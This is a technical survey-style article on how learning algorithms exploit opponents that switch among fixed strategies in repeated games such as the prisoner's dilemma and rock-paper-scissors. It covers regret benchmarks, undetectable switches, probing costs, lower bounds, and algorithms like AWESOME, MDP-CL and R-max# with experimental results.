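# Learning to exploit an opponent who switches between fixed strategies in repeated games

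## The game, the switching opponent and the measures of success

Learning to exploit a switching opponent is a problem in game theory and machine learning. In a repeated game, two players play the same small game, called the stage game, for many rounds. One player, the learner, tries to earn as much as it can. The other, the opponent, follows one fixed rule of play for a while and then switches to another without notice. If the learner knew the current rule, it could work out the most profitable reply. But it sees only moves, and has to infer from them both the rule and when it has changed. The learner loses payoff in every round it spends finding out or playing an outdated reply.

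"Opponent" simply means the other player. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) uses the word for cooperative and adversarial players alike, and many of the situations that motivate the research are friendly. In *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016) mention poker players who vary their style, but also students whose behaviour a tutoring system has to follow and the members of a robot soccer team.

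A strategy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing moves. It is stationary if the rule stays the same in every round. Its moves can still vary, because the rule can depend on what happened in recent rounds, but it cannot depend on the round number. "Play rock with probability 0.4 and paper with probability 0.6" is stationary and memoryless, since it ignores the past. "Repeat whatever the other player did last time" is stationary and conditional. "Cooperate until round 100, then defect" is not stationary. A switching opponent uses one stationary strategy for a stretch of rounds, called a phase, and then changes to another. Some researchers call such an opponent piecewise stationary.

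The best response to a strategy is whatever earns the learner the most against it. *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) defines a game's security level as the expected payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. A learner exploits an opponent when it earns more than this level by responding to how the opponent plays.

### The prisoner's dilemma and three strategies

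Much of the experimental work uses the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and the payoffs that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use are these, with the learner's payoff first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Learner defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the learner does better by defecting whatever the opponent does, and defecting guarantees it a payoff of at least 1. Repetition changes the problem because the opponent's next move may depend on the learner's current one.

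Three strategies for the repeated version recur in the literature. A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. A Bully player always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from Littman and Stone, who define Bully for any two-player game as a player that commits to the one move that gives it the highest payoff once the other player has adjusted to it. In some other games that move is cooperation.

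All three strategies fit into four entries, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Opponent's strategy | After both cooperated | After only the learner defected | After only the opponent defected | After both defected | Learner's best response | Learner's long-run payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | C | D | C | D | Always cooperate | 3 |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | Pavlov | 3 |
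| Bully | D | D | D | D | Always defect | 1 |

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) separates strategies that depend only on the other player's last move, such as Tit-for-Tat, from those that depend on both players' last moves, such as Pavlov. Pavlov, which the paper calls win-stay lose-shift, repeats a move that has just earned 3 or 4 and switches from one that has just earned 0 or 1.

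Always cooperating with a Pavlov player earns 3 a round, the same as the best response, as long as the two players' moves keep matching. If their last moves differed, the Pavlov player defects. A learner who keeps cooperating then earns 0 for ever, because the moves differ again each round and the Pavlov player keeps defecting. A learner who defects once makes the moves match, and cooperation resumes after one poor round. The best response has to cover this case because a learner facing a switching opponent can easily start a phase with moves that differ.

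These payoffs also limit how much any learner can expect to earn against a switching opponent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues simulated 1,000-round games in which the opponent had a 1 to 2 per cent chance each round of drawing a new strategy at random from the three. A player who always knew the current strategy averaged 2.32 to 2.33 a round, almost exactly the mean of 3, 3 and 1.

### A fixed opponent as a decision process

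While the opponent's strategy stays the same, the learner can treat the opponent as part of its environment. The repeated game then becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. It has a set of states, a set of available moves, the probability of each next state given the current state and move, and a reward for each move in each state. The process that a given opponent creates is called the induced decision process.

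Against a Tit-for-Tat opponent, the state is both players' last moves, with the opponent's listed first. Each cell below gives the learner's reward and the next state, both of which are deterministic.

| State (opponent, learner) | Learner now cooperates | Learner now defects |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, then C, C | 4, then C, D |
| C, D | 0, then D, C | 1, then D, D |
| D, C | 3, then C, C | 4, then C, D |
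| D, D | 0, then D, C | 1, then D, D |

The learner can now calculate its best response. Starting from mutual cooperation, defecting earns it 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. The opponent defects from the next round, so the learner earns 1 in each further round it defects, a loss of 2 compared with mutual cooperation, and 0 in the round it returns to cooperation, a loss of 3. Every spell of defection therefore loses more than it gains, so the learner should cooperate throughout.

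Rows one and three of the table are identical, and so are rows two and four, because Tit-for-Tat responds only to the learner's last move. Against Pavlov, the learner can earn 3 or 4 if the players' last moves matched and 0 or 1 if they differed. Against Bully, it can earn 0 or 1 in every row.

The construction extends to opponents with longer memories. Wang and Lin (2019) explain in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that an opponent who reacts to the last k rounds induces a process whose states are the last k pairs of moves. With two moves per player, that makes 4 states for k = 1, 16 for k = 2 and 64 for k = 3. They also prove that if the opponent always gives each move some positive probability, the learner has a best response that involves no randomness and needs to remember at most k rounds.

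In practice the learner has to estimate the process from play. It estimates the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after move a by dividing the number of times this happened by the number of times it chose a in s. This works only if the state records what the opponent's next move depends on. Littman and Stone paired a Tit-for-Tat player with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each move in each state, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the algorithm used its own previous move as the state, the Tit-for-Tat player averaged 2.95 a round late in the game, close to the 3 of full cooperation. It averaged 1.38 against a version with a single state, which could not connect a defection with the punishment one round later.

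When the opponent switches strategies, the learner faces a different decision process. Estimates from before the switch then mislead the learner, and it may not notice the change if the two strategies behave similarly against its current play.

### Fixed and moving benchmarks

How well a learner has done depends on the standard of comparison. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays rock for the first T/2 rounds and paper for the remaining T/2.

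The learner can play each move with probability one third. This is the game's Nash equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players follow it, neither can gain by changing alone. It earns 0 on average against every opponent, so no opponent can exploit it. The best single move is paper, which beats rock for T/2 rounds and then ties, for a total of T/2. Rock would total −T/2 and scissors 0. A player who knows which phase the opponent is in plays paper and then scissors, wins every round and earns T.

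Regret is the shortfall of the learner's earnings against a benchmark of this kind. Write a_t for the learner's move in round t, b_t for the opponent's move, and u(a, b) for the learner's payoff. Fixed-benchmark regret compares the learner with the best single move in hindsight:

$$R_{\text{fixed}} = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t)$$

Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, call it external regret, and other writers call it static regret. Tracking regret lets the benchmark change its move at the start of each of the ℓ phases:

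$$R_{\text{tracking}} = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \max_{a} \sum_{t \in \text{phase } j} u(a, b_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t)$$

In the example the two measures give very different verdicts on the same play:

| Learner's play | Earnings | Fixed-benchmark regret | Tracking regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (one third each) | 0 | T/2 | T |
| Paper throughout | T/2 | 0 | T/2 |
| Paper, then scissors | T | −T/2 | 0 |

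A learner can thus have zero fixed-benchmark regret and still miss half of the available winnings. A third phase widens the gap. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors for T/3 rounds each, every fixed move wins one phase, ties one and loses one. The best fixed move therefore earns 0, no more than the equilibrium strategy, while a player who knows the phase earns T.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, used a changing benchmark of this kind for forecasting. Their goal was a forecaster that does nearly as well as the best adviser in each segment of a sequence. Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, give the usual modern definition, in which the benchmark can change at any point, up to a fixed number of times. This benchmark is at least as demanding as the formula above, and with no changes allowed the definition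 reduces to fixed-benchmark regret.

The limit on the number of changes is essential. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability. Any learner earns 0 on average, but a benchmark chosen in hindsight that may change its move every round wins all T rounds. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) states more generally that if the benchmark may change without restriction, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Researchers normally call regret low when it grows more slowly than T, since the shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero.

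Both formulas take the opponent's moves as given, which is sound for a memoryless opponent but misleading for a conditional one. Two Tit-for-Tat players who cooperate for T rounds earn 3 each per round. Constant defection against the same list of cooperative moves would have earned 4, so the formula gives each player a regret of T, although a player who actually defected every round would soon have earned only 1 per round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use this failure to argue for versions of policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted. The sensible benchmark for tracking regret against conditional strategies is the payoff in each phase from the best response to the opponent's strategy, which is 3 per round against Tit-for-Tat.

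Besides the number of rounds T and the number of phases ℓ, the difficulty depends on N, the number of strategies the opponent might use. N is distinct from ℓ, since an opponent may switch often between two strategies or rarely among a thousand. In a game of 1,000 rounds with two strategies and 100 phases, the opponent has two ways to begin and about 6 × 10^138 ways to place the 99 switches. With a thousand strategies and a single switch, it has 1,000 × 999 choices of strategies and 999 places for the switch, or about a billion schedules in all. In the first case, nearly all the uncertainty is about timing, and the learner can reuse what it learned about each strategy the last time it appeared. In the second, most of the uncertainty is about which strategy the learner is facing. Assos and colleagues also separate the two numbers in their benchmark, which may switch many times among only a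 few distinct decisions.

Some algorithms detect the switch and learn again, assuming that each phase lasts long enough to make relearning worthwhile. Others keep a belief, which is a probability for each candidate strategy, and assume that the opponent's actual strategy is among the candidates. A third group guarantees low regret without modeling the opponent, but assumes that the opponent's moves do not depend on the learner's past actions.

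## Why a switching opponent is harder to exploit than a fixed one

### Learners designed for a fixed opponent

The learner's task is easiest when the opponent never changes, and several well-known algorithms assume exactly that. The simplest is fictitious play, which *Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter* (2013) traces to Brown in 1951. The learner counts how often the opponent has used each move, takes those frequencies for the opponent's strategy and plays the best response to them. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011), in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, write the update in a form that amounts to this:

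$$\sigma_t(b) = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right)\sigma_{t-1}(b) + \tfrac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{1}[b_t = b]$$

Here σ_t(b) is the estimated probability of move b after t rounds, and the last factor is 1 if the opponent played b in round t and 0 otherwise. The newest observation gets a weight of 1/t, so every round counts equally. This is right against a fixed memoryless opponent, because the frequencies approach the true probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm (2007), in *AWESOME*, tried it in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who played rock 40 per cent of the time and paper 60 per cent, and it very quickly settled on paper, the best response.

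Later designers also wanted a learner that would converge when playing a copy of itself, which fictitious play does not always do. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) proposed the WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast") principle, under which the learner adjusts its strategy quickly when losing and cautiously when winning. The proof that one version, WoLF-IGA, converges requires two players with two moves each, infinitely small adjustments, and a learner that can observe the opponent's move probabilities, not just its moves.

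AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") needs none of these conditions. The algorithm divides the game into blocks of rounds called epochs and starts by playing a precomputed Nash equilibrium strategy. After each epoch it compares the frequencies of the opponent's moves with the equilibrium probabilities. If they differ by more than a threshold, it picks a move at random and keeps playing it, switching only when another move would have done significantly better against the last epoch's frequencies. From then on it also compares the opponent's frequencies in each epoch with those in the previous one. If they differ too much, it treats the opponent as non-stationary, discards what it has learned and restarts from the equilibrium.

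Conitzer and Sandholm prove that AWESOME almost surely ends up playing a best response, provided that the other players eventually stop changing their strategies. An opponent who keeps switching never meets that condition. The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, so it doesn't guarantee convergence within a phase of 200 rounds. Banerjee and Peng, in *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, prove a similar result for opponents who are "eventually stationary", which also excludes an opponent who keeps switching. They also prove that their learner's average fixed-benchmark regret vanishes against any opponent, including one who switches, but fixed-benchmark regret is too weak a measure here, as the rock-then-paper game showed.

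All these results assume the opponent's strategy is memoryless. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to every frequency of cooperation, so a fictitious player defects forever against Tit-for-Tat and earns 1 a round instead of 3. To do better, it has to estimate the decision process that the opponent's strategy induces, which raises a further difficulty when the opponent switches.

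### Old observations outweigh new ones

Take the opponent who plays rock for T/2 rounds and then paper for T/2. Apart from the opening round, fictitious play answers rock with paper and wins throughout the first phase. In the second phase its count of rocks, L = T/2, stays in the record. After s rounds of paper, its estimate of the payoff from each move is proportional to the following:

| Learner's move | Estimated payoff, times the number of rounds |
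|---|---|
| Rock | −s |
| Paper | L |
| Scissors | s − L |

Fictitious play switches from paper to scissors only once the opponent has played paper for more than twice as long as it played rock (s > 2L). The game ends long before that, so fictitious play keeps playing paper, ties every round of the second phase and earns T/2 out of a possible T.

The result is worse when the opponent plays rock, then paper, then scissors for T/3 rounds each. Paper still has the highest estimate throughout the scissors phase, where it loses every round, so the learner earns nothing overall.

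The longer the opponent plays one strategy before switching, the longer the learner takes to adjust. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, found the same delay in a simulation of UCB-1, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, favouring those with a high average payoff or few trials. The simulation had three options, and one option's chance of paying out rose from 0.4 to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back in round 5,000. UCB-1 responded quickly to the improvement, because it had rarely tried that option and its estimate was still uncertain. After the drop, it took a very long time to return to the best option, because its average for the option that had dropped still included the earlier good results.

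A learner can adapt faster by forgetting old rounds. Smyrnakis and Leslie describe geometric fictitious play, which replaces the shrinking weight 1/t on each new round with a constant z. After a long run of rock, a learner with z = 0.1 changes to scissors once it has seen 11 rounds of paper, and one with z = 0.01 after 110. But a larger z makes the learner's estimate fluctuate more, because it rests on fewer rounds. Against the fixed opponent who plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper 60 per cent, the best response is paper, but the learner plays scissors whenever it estimates the probability of paper at more than two thirds. This happens in over a quarter of rounds with z = 0.1 and in under 3 per cent with z = 0.01.

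### Switches that leave no trace

Forgetting helps only if the new observations differ from the old ones. Suppose the opponent has been playing Bully and the learner has correctly worked out that it should defect. Both players defect in every round, so the learner visits only one state of the induced decision process and makes only one move there. If the opponent then switches to Tit-for-Tat, defecting after mutual defection still gives the learner a payoff of 1 and leads back to mutual defection. Every later observation fits both strategies, so no statistical test can reveal the switch while the learner keeps defecting. The learner continues to get 1 a round, when cooperation would get it 3.

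Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use this example and call the effect shadowing, which happens when two of the opponent's strategies lead to the same recurring states under the learner's current play. The three strategies in the prisoner's dilemma experiments allow six possible switches. The table assumes that, before the switch, play has settled into mutual defection against Bully and mutual cooperation against the other two.

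| Opponent switches | Opponent's next move, without and with the switch | Does the learner see it? | Loss per round if the learner keeps its old strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to Tit-for-Tat | D, D | No | 2 |
| Bully to Pavlov | D, C | At once | 0.5 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Bully | C, D | At once | 1 |
| Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov | C, C | No | 0 |
| Pavlov to Bully | C, D | At once | 0.5 |
| Pavlov to Tit-for-Tat | C, C | No | 0 |

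The learner cannot detect three of the six switches, but only the one from Bully to Tit-for-Tat harms it. It can detect a switch that lowers the payoff of what it is already doing, because it earns less. The switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat raises the payoff of something the learner has stopped doing, so its earnings do not change.

Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov behave identically as long as both players cooperate. The learner loses nothing by not knowing which one it faces, because cooperating is the best response to both. To tell them apart, it would have to defect. If it defects once and then cooperates, Tit-for-Tat defects once and returns to cooperation, whereas Pavlov keeps defecting. Against Tit-for-Tat, the learner earns 4 and 0 over those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, a loss of 2, and what it learns is useful only if something else disrupts cooperation.

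Exploiting the opponent can therefore be easier than the number of phases suggests, because the difficulty depends on how often the best response changes. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) makes this precise for a player who chooses among options with changing payoffs. Its method has a regret that grows with the square root of the number of times the best option changes, however often the payoffs themselves change, and does not require that number in advance.

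### Quick detection and false alarms

A visible switch can still be hard to recognise when the opponent plays at random. Suppose the opponent plays rock with probability 0.8 and paper with probability 0.2, then swaps the two probabilities. The learner could keep a counter that goes up by one for each paper and down by one for each rock, but never below zero, and declare a switch when it reaches a set limit.

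| Limit | Average delay after a real switch | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 rounds | 135 rounds |
| 6 | 9.4 rounds | 9,090 rounds |

A false alarm lowers the learner's payoff by 1.4 a round, because the learner changes from paper, which earns 0.8 against the mostly-rock strategy, to scissors, which loses 0.6. But waiting slightly longer before changing moves makes false alarms far rarer.

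The same trade-off explains why AWESOME slows down as the game goes on. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that with a fixed epoch length and fixed thresholds, every epoch has the same small chance that a stationary opponent will look non-stationary by luck. Over an endless game a false restart is then certain, and the algorithm never converges. They therefore lengthen the epochs and tighten the thresholds together, fast enough that the learner has a positive chance of never making another false restart. With the schedule from their experiments, successive epochs in two-player rock-paper-scissors last about 50, 340, 1,300 and 3,500 rounds.

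If the opponent switches early in the fourth epoch, the learner can keep playing an outdated response for more than 3,000 rounds, because it reconsiders only when an epoch ends. To converge against a fixed opponent, the learner must reconsider its response less and less over time, but it has to keep reconsidering when the opponent can switch.

*An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) tested WoLF-PHC, a practical version of the WoLF algorithm, against switching opponents. WoLF-PHC could adapt, but only slowly, if its learning rate and exploration did not decline over time.

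### The price of probing

To escape shadowing, the learner has to keep trying moves that look inferior, which Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call drift exploration. The case of an opponent switching from Bully to Tit-for-Tat shows how these moves can lower the learner's payoff.

While the opponent seems to be playing Bully, let the learner cooperate once every k rounds and defect otherwise. Against a real Bully, each such probe earns 0 instead of 1, so probing costs 1/k per round. Against a Tit-for-Tat player, the probe brings cooperation in the next round and gives the switch away. Suppose that in each round the opponent makes this switch with probability η. The switch then goes unseen for about k/2 rounds on average, at a loss of 2 in each, which comes to k per switch and ηk per round. The total cost per round is

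$$\frac{1}{k} + \eta k$$

The loss per round is smallest when its two terms are equal, at k = 1/√η, where it is 2√η. Over T rounds the opponent switches about ηT times. The number of phases, ℓ, differs from the number of switches by only one, so it is also about ηT, and the total loss is 2T√η ≈ 2√(ℓT).

With a switch probability of 1 per cent, the figures are as follows.

| Rounds between probes | Cost of probing per round | Cost of unseen switches per round | Total |
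|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In a game of 1,000 rounds, a learner that probes at the best interval loses about 200 points. It needs only a rough estimate of η, because probing twice as often or half as often as it should raises the loss by 25%.

The calculation assumes that a hidden switch may come in any round. If the opponent only alternates between Bully and Tit-for-Tat, the switch back to Bully is visible, so the learner needs to probe only during the Bully phases, and the loss falls to about √(ℓT). The loss could also be higher than calculated, because the formula leaves out the risk, raised by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, that a probe will itself provoke the opponent into changing strategy. Several algorithms schedule such probes automatically.

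Nearly all of this loss comes from not knowing when the switch happens. If the learner were told of each possible change of strategy, it could probe once each time and lose about 1 point per probe. Over 10,000 rounds with 100 switches, it would lose about 100 points, compared with about 2,000 for a learner that has to probe without knowing when the switches happen.

### Why the loss cannot fall much below √(ℓT)

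A better schedule of probes would not help much, because a learner with low regret in a fixed game must have high regret in some changing game. Garivier and Moulines prove this for the multi-armed bandit, where a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it chose. If a learner's expected regret over T rounds is R when nothing changes, then under mild conditions there is a game in which a previously inferior arm becomes the best for a while and the learner's expected regret is at least C·T/R, where C depends only on the payoffs.

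The product of a learner's regret when the payoffs stay fixed and its regret in some game where they change is at least C·T, so at least one of the two must reach √(CT). UCB-1 has a regret of order log T when the payoffs stay fixed, which is the best possible rate, so its regret must be on the order of T/log T in some game with a change. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 72,000, whereas a learner that balanced the two cases would have a regret of about 1,000 in each.

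*Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) extends the bound to ℓ phases with a construction that closely resembles the switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat. One arm always has a loss of 0.5, and the other has a loss of 1 in some phases and 0 in others, with no randomness. The proof lets the environment depend on the learner's algorithm and has three steps.

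1. Divide the game into ℓ/2 intervals of B = 2T/ℓ rounds, and begin each interval with the uncertain arm costing 1.
2. If the learner would try that arm at least √B/2 times on average during the interval, leave the cost at 1. The trials alone lose at least √B/4.
3. If it would try the arm less often, cut the interval into √B blocks of √B rounds. In at least one block, the learner is more likely than not to leave the arm alone. Lower the arm's cost to 0 at the start of that block, and the learner probably misses the change for √B rounds, for an expected loss of at least √B/4.

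Every interval therefore costs at least √B/4, and the sum over all intervals is proportional to √(ℓT).

A more general argument gives the same figure. Suppose the game is split into ℓ phases of n = T/ℓ rounds, each a new learning problem. If two options have random payoffs whose averages differ by ε, telling them apart takes about 1/ε² rounds. Each wrong choice in the meantime loses about ε on average, for a total of about 1/ε. The loss is largest, about √n, when ε is about 1/√n, just too small to detect before the phase ends. Over all ℓ phases, the loss is about ℓ√(T/ℓ) = √(ℓT).

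*Lower Bounds for Time-Varying Kernelized Bandits* (2024) uses this division into blocks to show that total regret is at least on the order of √(ℓT) for the problems it covers. The lower bound is higher for harder learning problems. In *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025), where the learner chooses from a continuous range of options, regret is about (T/ℓ)^(2/3) per phase, so the total becomes ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3).

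The two arguments describe different difficulties. The argument that splits the game into phases needs nearly equal options, and its lower bound would hold even if someone announced every switch. The construction by Wei and colleagues uses a large, constant difference between the arms, which a learner would discover with a single trial if it knew when to look. Shadowing in the prisoner's dilemma is a problem of the second kind.

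Algorithms can come close to this floor in much richer games. *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) studies games played as a sequence of moves, against an opponent whose choices do not depend on the learner's past play. Its bound on tracking regret contains the factor 1/ρ + ρS, where S is the number of switches and ρ is a parameter the user chooses. The two terms trade off in the same way as those in 1/k + ηk. The best choice, ρ = 1/√S, gives a bound proportional to √(ST), up to logarithmic factors and terms for the size of the game.

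### When the learner can see a switch without probing

The √(ℓT) loss from blind probing depends on the learner seeing only the results of its own choices. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner sees the opponent's move and knows the payoff table, so after every round it can calculate what each of its moves would have earned. Researchers call this full information. If the opponent changes from always playing rock to always playing paper, the learner sees the switch after one round and misses out on one point.

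Wei and colleagues show that, with one switch and no randomness, a learner who sees only its own payoffs must lose on the order of √T over T rounds in the worst case, while a learner with full information can keep its loss constant however long the game lasts.

The learner loses more against random but clearly different strategies, though the loss per switch stays modest. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an outdated reply loses 0.4 points a round after a switch to mostly paper and 1.4 after a switch back to mostly rock. With the limit at 6, the learner loses about 8.5 points per switch on average, or about 850 points over 100 switches in 10,000 rounds, and has about one false alarm. Raising the limit by 1 delays detection by fewer than two rounds and makes false alarms about four times rarer, so the loss per switch has to grow only like log T. Blind probing lacks this advantage,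 because halving the time that a switch stays hidden doubles the points lost to probes.

Full information does not help when the opponent's strategies are nearly alike, because the argument from random payoffs and small differences applies again. It also does not remove the need to probe a conditional opponent. The learner can know the whole payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma and see every move without knowing how an opponent who has defected a hundred times in a row would respond to cooperation. Having more candidate strategies to tell apart can further increase the learner's losses.

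## Detecting the switch and learning again

If an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma reacts only to the previous round, its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Tit-for-Tat, Pavlov and Bully are three of the infinitely many strategies of this kind. A learner can estimate the four probabilities from play in the same way for all of them, so nobody has to anticipate the opponent's strategy.

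The best argument for detecting switches and learning again is that this method can handle strategies nobody has written down. The learner keeps checking whether the opponent still behaves as it did earlier, and when it finds a mismatch, it discards its estimates and starts again. A new strategy produces a mismatch just as a familiar one does, so the method needs no list of candidate strategies, and the resources it uses do not grow with the number of candidates, N.

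Discarding old observations should also limit the damage from an opponent who plans its switches. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study learners whose behaviour depends only on how often the other player has used each move, as in fictitious play. A player facing such a learner can behave one way until the learner adjusts, then switch to profit from the adjustment. The deception bonus is the extra payoff that the best plan of this kind earns over the best fixed strategy. The deceiver profits only while the old counts still influence the learner, so a learner that drops them soon after the switch should lose less. Ahmadi and colleagues do not measure how much less, since their learners do not test for switches.

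### Comparing two models

MDP-CL, short for "Markov decision process, continuous learning", is the most direct version of the idea. The user chooses a window of w rounds and a threshold κ. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the algorithm in these steps:

1. Play random moves for w rounds and estimate the induced decision process from the results.
2. Calculate the best response to that model and play it.
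3. After every further w rounds, estimate a second model from later play and measure the distance between the two.
4. If the distance exceeds κ, discard both models and return to random play. Otherwise keep the current strategy.

Checking only at the end of each window delays detection. Suppose the opponent changes from always playing rock to always playing paper, the second model covers the latest 30 rounds, and the learner restarts if the estimated probability of paper has changed by more than a half. If the switch comes 20 rounds before a comparison, two thirds of the window is paper and the learner restarts at that comparison. If it comes 10 rounds before, only a third is paper, and the learner waits for the next comparison, 40 rounds after the switch. The average delay is 30 rounds, although the opponent's first play of paper already contradicted the model.

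The learner then loses more points while relearning. Random moves in the prisoner's dilemma earn an average of 2 points a round against Tit-for-Tat or Pavlov and 0.5 against Bully, while the best responses earn 3 and 1. Thirty rounds of random play therefore lose 30 points against Tit-for-Tat or Pavlov and 15 against Bully. Ten such periods in a 1,000-round game lose about 250 points, or 0.25 a round.

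MDP-CL also misses every switch that the learner's current play doesn't reveal, such as the one from Bully to Tit-for-Tat. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues therefore added drift exploration, using occasional random moves, and call this version MDP-CL(DE).

Researchers used a bargaining task to test how much randomness the learner needs. The learner is a buyer who values an item at 10, and buyer and seller take turns proposing a price. A fixed-price seller accepts nothing below 8, so the buyer should offer 8 at once and gain 2. A flexible seller also accepts 8, but after the second turn it will take 6, so the buyer should wait and gain almost 4. A buyer who always opens with 8 makes the same deal with both sellers, so it cannot notice when one replaces the other.

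Without drift exploration, MDP-CL earned 1.73 per negotiation. When it explored by making a random move in 10 to 40 per cent of decisions, it earned between 1.78 and 1.80. At 60 per cent it earned less than it did without exploration, and at 90 per cent it earned only 1.39. The gain is small because random moves also spoil deals the learner has already learned to make. The share of successful negotiations fell from 92 per cent at the lowest rate of exploration to 68 per cent at the highest.

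### Letting knowledge expire

Random exploration wastes moves on things the learner has just checked. R-max#, the main proposal of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, instead explores what the learner has gone longest without checking. It builds on R-max, a standard algorithm that assumes an untried move in any state earns the highest possible reward, so the learner is drawn to try every move in every state it can reach. After m trials of a move in a state, R-max treats that move as known there and uses its average result.

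R-max# adds a rule that erases a state-action pair's counts τ rounds after the pair became known and assumes the highest reward for it again. The learner therefore tries that pair again, and if the opponent has switched in the meantime, the new counts record the new strategy. For example, if the opponent has switched from Bully to Tit-for-Tat, the learner tries cooperating again because it has erased the poor results it got from cooperating with Bully.

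In the published pseudocode, the counts stop once a state-action pair is known, so the pair expires after τ rounds even if the learner visits it every round. The learner therefore periodically relearns the whole reachable game, whether or not the opponent has changed. The prisoner's dilemma has eight pairs, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues used m = 2, so each renewal takes at least 16 rounds. Against Tit-for-Tat or Pavlov, visiting every pair twice earns 32 points in those rounds, compared with 48 for cooperating throughout. With τ = 55, the learner loses roughly a quarter of a point per round against an opponent who never changes.

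The guarantee for R-max# depends on C, the number of rounds in which R-max, with high probability, tries every pair m times. The proof sets τ to 2C so that the learner can learn everything before its knowledge begins to expire. If the opponent switches just after the learner has renewed its model, the learner does not detect the switch until the next renewal, and may need 4C rounds in all to find a nearly optimal response to the new strategy. The proof therefore assumes that the opponent keeps each strategy for at least 4C rounds, though an opponent that switches after exactly 4C rounds could do so just as the learner is ready to exploit it.

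C is also very large in theory. The bound on the learning time grows with |S|²|A|h³/ε³, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and moves, h is the planning horizon in rounds and ε is the error the user tolerates. For the prisoner's dilemma, with a horizon of 10 rounds and an error of 0.1, this comes to 32 million rounds before constants and logarithms, while the phases in the experiments lasted about 100 rounds. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say their assumptions may be too strong to reflect the algorithm's practical performance, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

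A third algorithm, R-max# CL, runs both mechanisms at once. Knowledge expires as in R-max#, and every w rounds the learner compares two models as in MDP-CL and resets everything if they differ.

### What continued exploration earned

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues compared the algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma games described earlier, where the opponent redraws its strategy at random. The table gives average payoffs per round over 100 such games.

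| Algorithm | Switch rate 2% | Switch rate 1.5% | Switch rate 1% | Keeps exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the current strategy | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.33 | – |
| R-max# CL | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.09 | Yes |
| MDP-CL(DE) | 1.94 | 1.99 | 2.05 | Yes |
| MDP-CL | 1.70 | 1.79 | 1.84 | No |
| R-max# | 1.69 | 1.71 | 1.73 | Yes |
| WoLF-PHC | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 | Yes |

A player who always defects provides a useful baseline. It earns 1 against Tit-for-Tat and Bully, and 2.5 against Pavlov, which alternates between cooperating and defecting, so it averages 1.5 across the three without learning anything. At a switch rate of 1 per cent, R-max# CL obtained about 70 per cent of the available gain over this baseline, and R-max# alone obtained 27 per cent.

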